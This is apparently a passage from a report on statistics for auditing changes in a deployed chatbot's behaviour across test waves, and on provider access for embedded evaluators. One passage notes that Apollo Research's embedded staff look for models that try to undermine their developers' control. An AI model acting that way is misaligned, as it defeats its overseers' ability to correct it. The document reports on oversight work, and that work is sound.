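Suppose the pilot gives an output variance of 0.12, a residual grading variance of 0.08 and a grader-offset variance of 0.004. The residual combines disagreement over particular outputs with repeat noise. With yes/no labels, these variances are possible only if graders flag between 29% and 71% of outputs, so suppose the chatbot breaks the rule often and graders flag about 40%.

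Each wave averages over 60 × 5 = 300 outputs and 600 scores. If the same two graders score both waves, their offsets cancel in the difference, and the variance of the change is

2 × (0.12/300 + 0.08/600) = 0.00107

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points. If the auditor draws two new graders for the second wave, the offsets no longer cancel. They add 2 × 0.004/2 = 0.004 to the variance, which raises the standard error to 0.071.

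| Design | Standard error of the change | Smallest significant change |
|---|---|---|
| Same graders | 3.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Same graders, ten outputs per prompt | 2.3 points | 4.5 points |
| New graders in the second wave | 7.1 points | 14.0 points |
| New graders, ten outputs per prompt | 6.7 points | 13.2 points |
| New graders who also rescore the first wave | 3.3 points | 6.4 points |

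A rise from 40% to 50% would therefore be clear evidence of a change if the same graders scored both waves, but weak evidence if the second wave had new graders. If the graders have changed, doubling the number of outputs hardly helps. Having the new graders rescore the first wave's outputs requires 600 gradings but helps much more, because the same graders will then have scored both waves.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

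- Both waves use the same prompts and set-up, and the outputs are independent of each other.
- The residual grading errors are independent from one score to the next.
- The graders' standards do not shift between waves. If both graders become three points stricter, the measured change is wrong by three points, and the standard error does not reveal it.
- There is no prompt-by-time interaction, meaning that any change in the chatbot affects every prompt's violation rate equally.

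Rescoring all the first wave's outputs alongside the second wave's removes the need to assume that the graders' standards stayed the same between waves. Rescoring only the blinded fifth is a weaker check. If half the residual variance is repeat noise, rescoring 60 outputs measures a shift in the graders' standards with a standard error of 2.6 points, so it would probably miss a three-point shift.

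A prompt-by-time interaction matters only if the conclusion covers prompts outside the test. If the true changes vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is still 3.3 points for the 60 tested prompts but rises to 4.2 for prompts in general.

Auditors can also use the control model to correct the result, by subtracting the control's change from the chatbot's. If the control's outputs vary as much as the chatbot's, the corrected result has a standard error of 4.6 points. That is worse than 3.3 but better than 7.1, so the subtraction is worthwhile when the graders have changed and nobody can rescore the first wave. The correction assumes that each grader is equally strict towards both models.

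Auditors should calculate an interval for the change between waves instead of using the rule in *Don't Pass@k*, which is to check whether the two waves' intervals overlap. If the graders represent a larger pool, each wave's rate has a standard error of 5.0 points, so the intervals stop overlapping only after a change of almost 20 points. But when the same graders score both waves, a change of 6.4 points is already significant.

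### What NIST and UK AISI recommend

Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. They demonstrate one option, a generalized linear mixed model, which extends the mixed model to yes/no results. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but its intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the questions, which the evaluator can partly check.

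The statistical model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, the tested models averaged about 83% on both a table test, made up of word problems about tables, and a logic test, which asks whether arguments are valid. Compared with the logic test, their results on the table test were more consistent when the same question was repeated but varied more between questions. An auditor would therefore benefit more from repeating questions on the logic test and from adding questions to the table test. All three benchmarks have fixed correct answers, so an auditor who relies on graders has to add terms for them to the statistical model.

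*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) is a Bayesian version from UK AISI. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible before the data come in, and updates it with the data. HiBayES also uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the average of similar groups, more so when the group has little data. Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results per evaluation.

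In the two-wave example, a violation rate of 40% leaves a variance of 0.036 between prompts. If both graders flag all five outputs for one prompt, partial pooling would estimate that prompt's true rate at about 72% instead of 100%. The lower estimate is sensible for most prompts, since five outputs are weak evidence of a prompt's true rate. But it could mislead a regulator interested in that particular prompt, so the auditor should also report the raw count.

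Agents often pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt, so few tasks have a success rate near the average. Luettgau and colleagues recommend analyzing such data with a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate drawn from a shared distribution. This model fitted 11,650 attempts at GAIA, a set of agent tasks, better than a plain binomial model.

Pooling is most useful for predicting beyond the data. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five attempts per task to predict success measures for 60 attempts. A shared distribution reduced the average error from 13.65 points to 1.42 on GPQA, a science test, and from 12.90 to 4.84 on a set of 30 tasks called Trace. For measures that needed no more attempts than had been collected, the plain estimate was better on Trace and on a set of maths problems. An auditor who wants only the overall rate from a balanced design gains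 little from pooling.

### Hierarchical models with few graders

The examples in HiBayES don't include grader effects. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for each grader's strictness, for graders who favour certain models and for disagreement over particular items. Its model can also put an interval around Krippendorff's alpha and separate noise from systematic disagreement. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can recover known effects but not how well it works in a real audit.

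A hierarchical model can't make up for having too few graders. With two, there is only one difference from which to estimate how much graders in general vary, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. In several of their examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior under which the standard deviation between groups is likely to be around 0.1 or less in log-odds. This prior would be too narrow for the grader offsets in the two-wave example. Their variance of 0.004 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.26 in log-odds at a 40% rate, and the prior gives less than a 1% chance to anything that large. An auditor who used it would be far too certain about the results other graders would give, and the usual convergence checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because they test the computation and not the prior.

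With only two or three graders, it is safer to treat them as a fixed panel and limit the conclusion to that panel. If the conclusion has to cover other graders, the auditor can have more graders score a subset of outputs, or repeat the analysis with several priors and report all the results.

Evidence of no change also needs care. Luettgau and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if one system's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A very small test would easily meet this condition because its interval is so wide. Dubois and colleagues describe a better rule, in which the auditor sets a range of negligible differences in advance and requires the whole interval for the difference to fall inside it. They suggest a range of about four points either way at a 40% rate. The two-wave design couldn't meet that requirement even if the measured change were zero, because its interval is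 6.4 points either way.

Auditors who prefer to avoid priors can use *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which offers mostly non-Bayesian methods for small samples, though one of its recommended intervals is Bayesian. It also warns against running statistics directly on model graders' raw scores, a mistake that using a hierarchical model doesn't prevent.

### What only providers can supply

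If the violation rate rises by ten points, the graders have rescored the first wave and the control model is stable, the auditor can be fairly confident that the chatbot's behaviour changed. Statistical change tests could add evidence, but only the provider can say whether it changed the model, system prompt or routing.

| What the provider supplies | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Whether the old results recur when the old model runs again |
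| A change log | What changed between the waves, and when |
| Routing records for the auditor's requests | Which model and type of server answered each one |
| Log-probabilities | Whether even a small change occurred |
| Attestation of the served model | Whether the claimed weights and software produced the answer |

None of these measures is enough alone. A pinned model can still run on faulty servers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in August 2025, so the auditor also needs routing records. A change log helps only if it covers system prompts, default settings and serving software as well as models. Protected hardware can attest to a digital fingerprint of the weights, so two auditors could confirm that they had tested the same closed model without seeing its weights.

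### The access announced in late 2026

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools. Such access might let them look up change logs or routing records. But its stated purpose is to assess the risks of building Anthropic's models, which is a separate task from checking which version a public endpoint served on a certain day.

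Other auditors would also depend on what METR can publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of one six-week pilot. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety documents. The list does not include change logs, routing records or attestation. Transluce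 can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo Research has broader terms in some respects. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months on training, evaluations and internal deployment. They are looking for models that try to undermine their developers' control, so their work is also not a check on the public service. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

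So neither company's announcement gives ordinary auditors the records they need to explain a disagreement, though embedded evaluators could help in future. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims. A provider could make a similar claim about its service, such as "this endpoint has run the same weights and system prompt since 1 October", and an embedded evaluator could check it against internal records.

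Providers have already supplied some of this material for individual evaluations. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final version, along with its raw reasoning and a guide for outside assessors on setting up the test software. Such access and guidance reduce uncertainty about which version was tested and how it was set up. However, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account.

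### Cost, security and privacy

Providers can reasonably object to some of these requests. Keeping every old version available would occupy expensive chips, but an auditor usually needs only one version for a limited period, such as until the second wave ends and any dispute is settled. The provider could run that version at low capacity. Attestation slowed a small Llama model by only about 3% in a test by Cai and colleagues, but that is little evidence about a frontier model spread over many chips.

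Security is a stronger objection to sharing log-probabilities, which reveal more about a model than its text does and could help a competitor train an imitation. A provider could limit them to approved auditors and a few tokens per request. Anthropic also argues that some internal information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, citing details of computing power and training as examples. A useful change log doesn't need to include either. An entry such as "system prompt changed, 16 April" reveals very little and would help an auditor know where to look.

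Privacy is a good reason to withhold other customers' routing records, but not the auditor's own. The auditor could test the chatbot through ordinary accounts, then send the provider the request numbers and ask which version of the chatbot and which type of server handled each one. The provider would not know during the test which requests belonged to the audit, so it could not easily treat them differently.

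Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to allow time for fixes before they publish. The delay protects users if the finding is dangerous, but anyone who repeats the test after publication will be testing a different system. The provider should record the date of the fix and keep the earlier version available to other auditors, with restricted access if the flaw is dangerous.
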